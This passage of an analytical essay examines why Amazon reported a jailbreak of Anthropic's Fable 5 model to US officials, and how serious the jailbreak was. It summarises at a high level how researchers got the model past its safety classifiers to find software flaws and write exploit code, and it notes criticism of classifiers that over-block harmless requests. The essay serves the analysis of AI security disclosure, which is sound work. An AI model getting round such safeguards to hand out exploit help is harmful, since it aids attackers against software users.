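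An unpredictable threat can be more frightening, though. Anthropic now knows that Amazon may report a flaw in one of Anthropic's models to the cabinet, and that the government may react very strongly. That could make Anthropic more anxious to stay on good terms with Amazon. It could equally persuade Anthropic to rely more on Google and other suppliers, which would defeat the purpose of the warning if Amazon meant to stop Anthropic from moving closer to Google.

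Amazon later gained a little influence by helping draft the common scale for jailbreaks. But Google, which is not known to have reported anything, got the same role, and Jassy probably did not foresee the project.

A more modest version of the leverage claim is more plausible. Jassy may have expected officials to press Anthropic for a day or two, and he may not have minded if the company learned that Amazon had influence in Washington. This would not have required him to predict the order or risk much of Amazon's money, and it makes better commercial sense than trying to remove competition for Nova or Continuum. But it still depends on him having considered Amazon's bargaining position when he brought up the jailbreak on a call about something else, and nobody has reported that he did.

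## Pragmatism as protecting Amazon's standing in Washington

Jassy may have been thinking less about Anthropic than about Amazon's relationship with the US government. Under this explanation, Amazon needs the government's goodwill because it is both a customer and a regulator, so passing on a security finding was prudent even if it harmed Anthropic. This is an obvious way to read "pragmatic" in Gizmodo's subheading, although Dellinger never discusses it.

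Few people have argued for this explanation in public. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, describes a "benefit-of-the-doubt view" that Fable 5 had unnerved Amazon, which wanted to keep the government informed. This view combines the government-relations and security explanations, and Roytburg doesn't endorse it. The article also quotes two technology analysts who put more weight on competition. David Linthicum expected Amazon to see Anthropic as "the enemy in many cases", and Dion Hinchcliffe thought a stumble by the leading lab would do Amazon little harm. An anonymous blog post, Collectivescape's *The $25 Billion Bet That Backfired* (2026), treats Jassy's call as risk management.

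### The government as a customer

AWS sells computing to much of the American security establishment. Its main known contracts include these:

| Customer | Reported value | Who shares it |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and other intelligence agencies | "Tens of billions" of dollars over 15 years | AWS and four other companies |
| National Security Agency | $10 billion over 10 years | AWS alone |
| Defense Department, for all its branches | Up to $9 billion | Several companies |
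| Department of Homeland Security | Nearly $2.6 billion over up to five years | AWS alone, with separate contracts planned for its competitors |
| Air Force | $581 million | AWS alone |

The first three values come from GovConWire, ExecutiveGov and AFCEA's *Amazon Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Contract*. The others come from FedScoop's *AWS secures $2.6B DHS-wide cloud project* and CRN's *AWS Wins $581M Cloud Deal From U.S. Air Force’s Cloud One Program*.

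Actual spending can be much lower than these values. The Defense Department committed no money when it signed its $9 billion contract, and by the end of the last fiscal year it had ordered just over $3.9 billion of services from all the companies combined, MeriTalk reported. AWS's orders include secret-level cloud services worth up to $886 million, according to the contract database HigherGov, and $398 million of work for the Missile Defense Agency, according to OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026).

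Spread evenly over their terms, those two orders and the National Security Agency and Homeland Security contracts bring AWS at most $1.9 billion a year. That is about 1% of its sales, and less than a fifth of the $11 billion a year that Anthropic has promised on average. The CIA contract would raise the total, but nobody has published AWS's share of it. If Jassy had compared only what the government and Anthropic pay, he would probably have protected Anthropic.

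But Amazon expects much more government business. It announced a $50 billion infrastructure expansion in autumn 2025, and it is offering intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits to move their work to AWS by October 2030, according to Amazon. Civilian agencies got a similar offer under an August 2025 agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency (GSA, 2025). On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon cleared AWS and seven other companies to put their AI on its classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). DW noted that the Pentagon left out Anthropic.

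In the Fable 5 affair, officials took Amazon's finding to one of these customers, the National Security Agency, which had reportedly been pushing for export controls before the launch. AWS has a $10 billion cloud contract with the agency and would not have wanted it to learn about the jailbreak from someone else.

### The government as a regulator

In June 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was considering a lawsuit over the way Amazon sells advertising. That business brought in $68.6 billion the year before, and the penalties could run into billions, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Faces Billions in Penalties From Potential FTC Ad Suit* (2026). The FTC was already suing Amazon for antitrust violations over its pricing. That trial is set to start on 29 March 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*, but the two sides have since argued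 over whether to keep that date, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*.

Another regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), had just helped Amazon. The licence for Amazon Leo, the company's satellite internet network, required it to launch 1,616 satellites by 30 July 2026. Amazon had asked in January for two more years, but the FCC waived the deadline instead, GeekWire reported. In its order of 5 June, the FCC set the condition that satellites Amazon launches late get lower priority in the use of radio frequencies until the company builds satellites faster.

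The evidence for a bargain between Jassy and the government is poor, though the dates might suggest one. The FCC granted its waiver six days before Jassy's call. HigherGov's *Department of Homeland Security (DHS), Department-Wide Cloud (Cumulus)* (2026) gives the award date of the $2.6 billion contract as 11 June, the day he spoke to Bessent. But the department had been planning the contract since January, had published its justification in April, and intended to sign similar contracts with Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

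On 31 August, less than three months after the call, the FTC sued Amazon over advertising, joined by a bipartisan group of 22 attorneys general (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Sues Amazon for Deceptive Digital Advertising Sales*, 2026). They accuse Amazon of overcharging advertisers by tens of billions of dollars. WNYC's *The U.S. sues Amazon again* calls the case the third major federal lawsuit against the company. If Jassy hoped his report would make regulators more lenient, it didn't work with the FTC. He is more likely to have wanted to avoid antagonising the government than to have expected a particular favour.

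### Jassy's dealings with the administration

Jassy has stayed on good terms with the Trump administration. In January 2026 he joined the president at a White House screening of Amazon's documentary about the first lady, according to TheWrap's *‘Melania’ Doc Screens at White House After Alex Pretti Was Shot*. Superville (2026) reported in *Now playing at the Trump Kennedy Center* that Melania Trump produced the film.

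Shortly before 4 March, Jassy met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was threatening to declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. When the subject came up, Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side, two people briefed on the meeting told Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*. He avoided an argument with a powerful official rather than defend a company in which Amazon had invested billions. This mattered because the views of Anthropic's largest investors would count for more than those of the roughly 270 others, according to Fortune (2026).

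However, Jassy may not have been putting Amazon first. Other investors also kept quiet. One told Albergotti that speaking up might inflame the dispute, and another said Anthropic had asked them to say nothing. Jassy did discuss the matter with Amodei, and a trade group that includes Amazon sent a letter of concern that did not name Anthropic, according to ARY News' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*. Amazon seems to have been willing to object to the government's conduct as part of a group, but not through Jassy in a private meeting.

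### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic had been at odds with the administration since May 2025, over issues such as state AI laws and the use of its models by law enforcement. That October David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people to get rules that would suit it. Herrera and Nolan reported that he had earlier called the company "woke".

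The worst dispute was over military use of Claude. Anthropic already supplied the Pentagon, and owed its head start there partly to Amazon, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Its contract terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI attacks targets without a human decision, and for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth wanted the right to use it for anything lawful. The main events, most of them from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which relies on the later court opinion, were these:

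- January 2026: Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- 24 February: he met Amodei and gave him until 27 February to accept.
- 26 February: Anthropic refused.
- 3 March: Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk.
- 6 March: the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

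The administration also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The supply-chain label, which it had never before applied to an American business, barred defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. AWS is one of those contractors, so Amazon had to comply with the ban on its partner's model.

Anthropic challenged the designation in court. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case on 19 May, about three weeks before Jassy's call, and ruled against the company 2–1 on 25 September. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority reasoned that the department could not be sure Claude would work as needed in a military operation, because Anthropic builds in restrictions that had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech claim,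 finding that the department had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because it supported AI regulation.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with a California federal court's decision on a parallel designation (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

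### Whether a severe response was foreseeable

If the account of Jassy's meeting with Hegseth is right, Jassy had heard about the tension from the Defense Secretary in person, which supports Herrera and Nolan's view that he almost certainly knew about it. By June, Jassy also knew that the government had been willing to take an unprecedented step against Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Hegseth was still calling Amodei an "ideological lunatic" at the end of April, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

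But relations with the White House had improved since March. Mythos had made Anthropic useful to the agencies that protect the country's computers. Axios reported that the White House had led the thaw, and that Bessent had worked with Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, to bring the company back into contact with the government. So Jassy took his finding to one of the officials who had helped Anthropic, though Hegseth would have been a better choice if he had wanted the harshest possible response.

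A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was "completely unrelated" to the order, and Sacks also denied a connection. Both had a reason to deny it, since a connection would have made the order look like retaliation. Hegseth made their denials less convincing on 14 June, when he boasted that his department had thrown Anthropic out "forever". Even so, the dispute gave Jassy reason to think only that officials might be harsher with Anthropic than with another company. He could not have known from it that they would use export controls or act the next day.

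### The cost of keeping quiet

Suppose hackers had used Fable 5 to attack a large bank in July, and investigators had then discovered that Amazon, a host and reseller of the model and an investor in Anthropic, had found the jailbreak and not told the government. Amazon would have had to explain why to agencies that trust AWS with classified information, and probably to Congress.

Amazon reportedly told Anthropic about the flaw promptly, so its choice was whether to tell the government as well. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, told Roytburg that the normal response to a jailbreak is to tell the developer and let it fix the problem. These are the likely results for Amazon of each course:

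| What happens next | If Amazon also tells officials | If Amazon tells only Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic fixes the flaw before anybody exploits it | Some credit with officials and some irritation at Anthropic | No harm to Amazon |
| Officials learn of the flaw from somebody else | Amazon has nothing to explain | Officials ask why a major contractor did not tell them |
| Hackers use the flaw in a serious attack | Amazon can show that it gave a warning | Amazon shares the blame, and may face investigations and lose contracts |
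| Officials respond too harshly | Amazon's stake loses value, its customers lose a model and Anthropic trusts it less | This happens only if officials hear of the flaw some other way |

Telling officials was not necessarily the safe course, because they might respond harshly. Suppose again, as in the invented example about Anthropic's share listing, that the report had a 5% chance of leading to a long ban, giving Amazon an expected loss of $2.4 billion. If the chance of an attack that exposed Amazon's silence was 1%, the attack would have to cost Amazon about $240 billion, almost 9% of its market value, to justify the risk of telling. If the chance of a long ban was only 0.1%, an attack costing about $5 billion would be enough. Telling officials was therefore a cautious choice only if Jassy thought a severe response very unlikely.

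Officials were much more likely to learn of the flaw from somebody else, such as one of the other companies that called them, than from an attack. If the government had asked Amazon for its view of Fable 5, as Politico's source said, leaving out the jailbreak would have misled an important customer. Few chief executives would take that risk for a supplier, even one they had invested heavily in.

Amazon does not seem to have treated Fable 5 as an urgent liability on its own platform. According to The Next Web, Amazon's spokesperson pointed out that the shutdown had affected AWS too, so Amazon apparently kept offering the model until the order. If Amazon had mainly feared blame for an attack, it might have suspended sales while Anthropic worked on a fix. But it had very little time to decide, and its contract may not have allowed a suspension.

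### An explanation that fits too much

The government-relations explanation fits Amazon's public statement about governments seeking its counsel, but it would also fit almost anything Jassy might have done, so his actions give it little support. Protecting Amazon's relations with the government could explain both why he kept quiet about Anthropic in front of Hegseth in March and why he spoke up about the company to Bessent in June. If he had said nothing in June, commentators could have said that he was keeping Amazon out of another dispute.

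This explanation, like the grievance one, would be easier to test if we knew whether Amazon reports similar flaws in other companies' models. It would also help to know which other companies called. If they had no dispute with Anthropic, they may simply have thought it wise to tell the government what they knew. Internal messages would be better evidence, particularly any advice from Amazon's lobbyists or lawyers before 11 June.

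A person familiar with the affair told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House". This was a prediction about how companies would behave after the order, so it does not show that Jassy was afraid of the White House before it.

How well this explanation works depends heavily on how the conversation started. If officials asked Amazon about Fable 5, the company's dependence on the government almost fully explains an honest answer. It explains less if Jassy volunteered the finding during a call about another subject, as Fortune's sources said, because nobody on the call would have known if he had left it out. Anthropic had also barely had time to start on a fix.

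## Concern about security as the motive

The security explanation, which Gizmodo left out, is that Jassy told officials about the jailbreak because he thought it was dangerous. The jailbreak now looks minor, which makes this easy to dismiss, but it helps to ask three things separately:

- Was Jassy sincere? Did he believe the jailbreak was dangerous when he spoke to Bessent?
- Was that belief reasonable, given what he could have known on 11 June?
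- Was it correct?

Nearly all the published evidence is about whether the alarm over Fable 5 was correct, but an alarm can be sincere and reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong.

### How serious the finding was

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards were meant to stop it from identifying, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic mentioned the exploit code in its account of 30 June, but in its statement on the night of the order it had described only the identification of flaws.

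Exploit code is closer to an attack than a description of a flaw is, so this was a significant omission. But Anthropic reported that every model it tested could write the same code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Many weaker models could find the same flaws too. If so, an attacker who got past Fable 5's safeguards in this way gained nothing they couldn't already get from other models. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

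The best-informed outside opinion comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, a company that helps organisations deal with reports of flaws in their software. She also sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says the researchers tested the models on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. She concluded that Fable 5 had done routine defensive work, and that preventing it from doing so would make it worse at repairing software.

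Moussouris was partly right about that, since the classifier Anthropic trained to block the technique also blocks a larger number of harmless requests. In July she complained about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

Andrew Morris, founder of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that Fable 5 had found bugs in at least four programs. He called this "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information", according to GeekWire.

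Many other security professionals agreed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross, which SC Media dates to Sunday 14 June. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports about 100 signatures by Monday, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports nearly 150 by Tuesday. The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and asked for the controls to be lifted.

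iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* noted that the signatories did not dispute that these models can write working exploits. They wrote that AI had been doing this "at superhuman levels since last year". Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less capable Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine". Such claims are a good argument against singling out Fable 5, but they do little to show that concern is unwarranted, and they fit Jassy's reported concern about every laboratory's frontier models.

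The administration, by contrast, considered the jailbreak serious. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks argued that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, so it should treat a bypass that let people operate the weapon as serious. His argument depends on the bypass having given people Mythos's dangerous abilities, which Anthropic and Moussouris deny. Sacks also wrote that the "trusted partner" disagreed with Anthropic about how serious the jailbreak was. If he described Amazon's view accurately, this is the most direct public evidence that Amazon was alarmed, though he was defending the order at the time.

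By 27 June several agencies had decided that Fable 5 could safely return, but the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had not yet agreed, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* reported that when Lutnick cleared the model, he said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it. His wording does not show whether he still thought the original finding had been serious.

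### Who had read Amazon's report

Amazon, officials and Anthropic all had the report. Anthropic gave Moussouris a copy and asked for her opinion. She wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it, and that her fellow signatories had not. GeekWire does not explain how Morris knew what was in the report.

The people who signed the letter knew well what models like Fable 5 can do in general, and they were judging that rather than Amazon's evidence. Moussouris had the evidence, but only because one side of the dispute had chosen her to see it. Some officials distrusted her because of her politics. Kahn relays an Axios report in which a source said the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". That has no bearing on whether she described the tests correctly, and nobody appears to have publicly disputed her description.

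Anthropic has since proposed four criteria for rating jailbreaks, as part of the common scale it is drafting with Amazon and others. Nobody has published a score for Amazon's finding, but the public accounts suggest roughly the following:

| Criterion | What it measures | Likely rating of Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes users beyond the tools they already have | Low, because weaker models did the same things |
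| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it helps with | Low, if Anthropic is right that it unlocked only one behaviour |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little work an attacker needs to do to use it | Fairly low, because Moussouris describes a manual process with several steps |
| Discoverability | How easily other people could find the technique | High, because the requests were of a kind that defenders make every day |

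The high discoverability rating is a reason to fix the problem quickly, but the behaviour a technique unlocks limits how dangerous it can be, even if anybody can find it.

*The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, sets out a better argument for alarm before rejecting it. On this argument, the flaws that Fable 5 found may have been trivial, but what matters is that the safeguards failed within two days, because nothing else kept the public from using Mythos. An attacker also may not need a universal jailbreak if several narrow ones, used in turn, would be enough.

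Anthropic says the technique did not release the model's dangerous capabilities, because it reached only into the classifiers' safety margin. As thezvi points out, an experiment could settle the matter. Testers would take real software with a flaw that Mythos can exploit but weaker models cannot, then try to get Fable 5 to exploit it using Amazon's technique. Success would show that the jailbreak was serious.

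Nobody has published such a test. The National Security Agency examined Amazon's findings and may have tried something similar, but its results are not public. On the available evidence, the finding was probably minor, so Jassy was probably wrong if he thought otherwise.

### Why Amazon might have been more worried than outsiders

Amazon had seen the capabilities behind Fable 5's safeguards. Through Project Glasswing, it had used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its own software. By the time the programme began in April, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*.

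AWS used the model on some of its most critical code. Amy Herzog, the head of security at AWS, wrote in its *Building AI defenses at scale* that the model had helped her staff find more to strengthen in that code, even though other AI tools were already reviewing it continuously. The model also needed less guidance from engineers than earlier models. She expected a wave of models able to build working exploits "at a scale and speed we haven't seen before".

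Herzog published this two months before the dispute, so she can't have written it to justify Jassy's call. In its April notice to Bedrock customers, *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), AWS likewise described a "deliberately cautious approach" to release that it shared with Anthropic. But both pieces promote AWS products, and companies have commercial reasons to describe a new model as formidable. They also give the views of AWS's security staff, not necessarily Jassy's.

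Anthropic had encouraged this worry. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic feared Mythos would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. When it expanded Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that such an attack could affect more than 100 million people for most partners. AWS hosts software for millions of customers, so Jassy had good reason to think these warnings applied to his company.

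However, not everyone familiar with Mythos was alarmed. The open letter's signatories included people from Google and Nvidia, which were also Glasswing launch partners, though these signatories may not have used the model themselves.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) appeared to share Jassy's general worry but thought the government's action would not help. He wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* that the real problem was the growing ability of AI models in general rather than any particular model.

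Jassy could reasonably have been alarmed on 11 June. According to Herrera and Nolan, his researchers had documented the jailbreak as giving access to information that could be used in a cyberattack. He is not a security researcher, and a chief executive can reasonably rely on specialists for such a judgement. Anthropic did not publish its fullest explanation of why its classifiers block harmless requests until 30 June. Before then, someone who saw Fable 5 refuse a request and then comply with a similar one could easily have concluded that the main defences had failed.

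In an earlier article, *The Once And Future Fable #2*, thezvi, a critic of the order, thought a real danger was unlikely but could not be ruled out until somebody had checked the technical claims.

Moussouris wrote that Amazon's researchers gave the same tasks to Mythos and to an Opus model, a less capable kind that Anthropic already sold to the public. This counts against Amazon, because its researchers could have noticed that Fable 5 was doing little that customers could not already get. If they noticed and told Jassy, he had much less reason to be alarmed. If they left it out of a short summary, the mistake was more theirs than his. His alarm was reasonable if he had heard only that the safeguards had failed, which may well be all he had heard.

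### Thompson's argument about Anthropic's responsibility

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, thought Anthropic had brought much of the trouble on itself. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, published on 15 June, he asked why the company had released Fable 5 at all if Mythos was so dangerous, and why it was fighting a government that was doing what Anthropic claimed to want. He thought the exact strength of Mythos mattered little, because the next model, or the one after that, would be powerful enough to justify the government's concern. In its summary of a later article by Thompson, that week's Stratechery digest called the administration "very likely wrong about Fable" but said this was "ultimately Anthropic's responsibility".

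Thompson's argument was about the government, but it also applies to Jassy. Anthropic had spent two months telling its partners that Mythos could do enormous harm in the wrong hands. On this view, Amazon believed those warnings and so naturally reacted strongly when the safeguards on a public version of the model appeared to fail.

But Anthropic had said both that Mythos was dangerous and that the safeguards made Fable 5 safe enough to sell, and it had warned at the launch that people would find some jailbreaks. Someone who took all of this seriously would have expected narrow jailbreaks and asked how bad this one was. Thompson's argument therefore makes it easier to believe that Jassy was sincere, but it does less to show that his alarm was reasonable. Even if Anthropic's warnings made an overreaction more likely, the people who overreacted are still responsible for checking their facts.

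### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers have an established way of handling flaws, called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. Moussouris helped write the international standards on the subject.

Amazon followed the first step, reportedly notifying Anthropic promptly, although Kahn wrote that it was unclear exactly when. Moussouris's account suggests that Anthropic already had the report before the order and was getting an outside opinion on it, as a responsible maker should. But Jassy spoke to senior officials within two days of the launch, before Anthropic could reasonably have finished this work.

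Jassy may have tried to speak to Amodei first. Hugo Lowell of WIRED, whom thezvi quotes, cited a person familiar with the matter who said Jassy called Amodei, got no answer and then called Bessent. Trying to reach Anthropic's chief executive first would be a sign of good faith. But thezvi doubts that a missed call was the reason Jassy went to the government, and this version is hard to reconcile with Fortune's, in which White House officials sent him to Bessent. Lowell also reported that Amazon found the jailbreak through regular testing of a model it hosts. If that is right, its researchers were not looking for something to use against Anthropic.

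The 90-day custom does not fit jailbreaks very well. Makers of ordinary software need time because a fix protects people only once they have installed it. Anthropic can change the safeguards on Fable 5 for everyone at once, or switch the model off, so someone who finds a jailbreak could reasonably expect it to act faster. Anthropic had a new classifier by 30 June, three weeks after the launch.

Telling the government in confidence also differs from publishing. Coordinated disclosure is meant to keep a flaw from attackers until somebody has fixed it, and a private call to Bessent did not give the technique to anyone likely to misuse it. People who find flaws sometimes bring in a government agency themselves, especially when a flaw affects many people.

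Jassy had several good reasons to tell the government early:

- Fable 5 was already on sale worldwide, so anybody else who found the technique could use it immediately. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentions another researcher who had claimed a jailbreak within days of the launch.
- Intelligence agencies might have known whether hostile groups were already using it, which Amazon and Anthropic might not.
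- The administration wanted such information. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has since promised to tell officials itself about significant jailbreaks.
- Officials may have asked. An anonymous source told thezvi that the White House had approached Amazon to test Fable 5, much as Politico's source said.

Jassy also had good reasons to wait. People usually take a problem to a higher authority when a product's maker has ignored them or refused to fix it, but nobody has reported that Anthropic did either before Jassy spoke to Bessent. There was no agreed scale for rating jailbreaks, so officials could not easily tell a minor one from a disastrous one. Jassy and Bessent were also poorly equipped to discuss the details, and thezvi blames much of what followed on a "game of telephone" between two people without technical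 expertise.

Amazon could have avoided that problem by going to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. The center's researchers could have run the same requests through weaker models and reported how little the results differed. It is not publicly known whether anyone at Amazon contacted them.

An overreaction would also have hurt Amazon's own security staff, who used Mythos for defence. Jassy probably did not expect the government to take it away, but the possibility gave him a reason to explain the finding carefully. Critics can fairly blame Amazon if it failed to tell officials that other models could do the same. Moussouris has described the researchers' paper, but nobody has published a full account of what Jassy said about it.

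Telling the government was defensible, but taking the matter to a cabinet member so soon was probably a mistake unless officials had asked for Amazon's findings. A worried executive might easily make that mistake.

### What a weak finding would show

If Amazon's finding was as weak as Moussouris thinks, Jassy's alarm was mistaken. Whether it was also unreasonable depends on what his staff had told him. A weak finding would be little evidence that he was insincere, because people who sincerely report a danger early often overestimate it.

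Learning that the finding was weak would be only slight evidence that Jassy was using security as a pretext. Suppose we began by thinking he was equally likely to be sincere or using a pretext. Suppose also that a finding reported this early would turn out to be weak 60% of the time if the executive was sincere, and 80% of the time if security was a pretext. Learning that the finding was weak would then lower the chance that Jassy was sincere from 50% to about 43%. These percentages are invented, but the drop would be much larger only if sincere executives rarely raised false alarms.

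Learning that Jassy knew the finding was weak when he called would be far more damaging. A message in which his researchers told him before the call that older models could do the same would be strong evidence that he knew. If they had instead told him that Fable 5's main defences had failed, that would be enough to explain his alarm.
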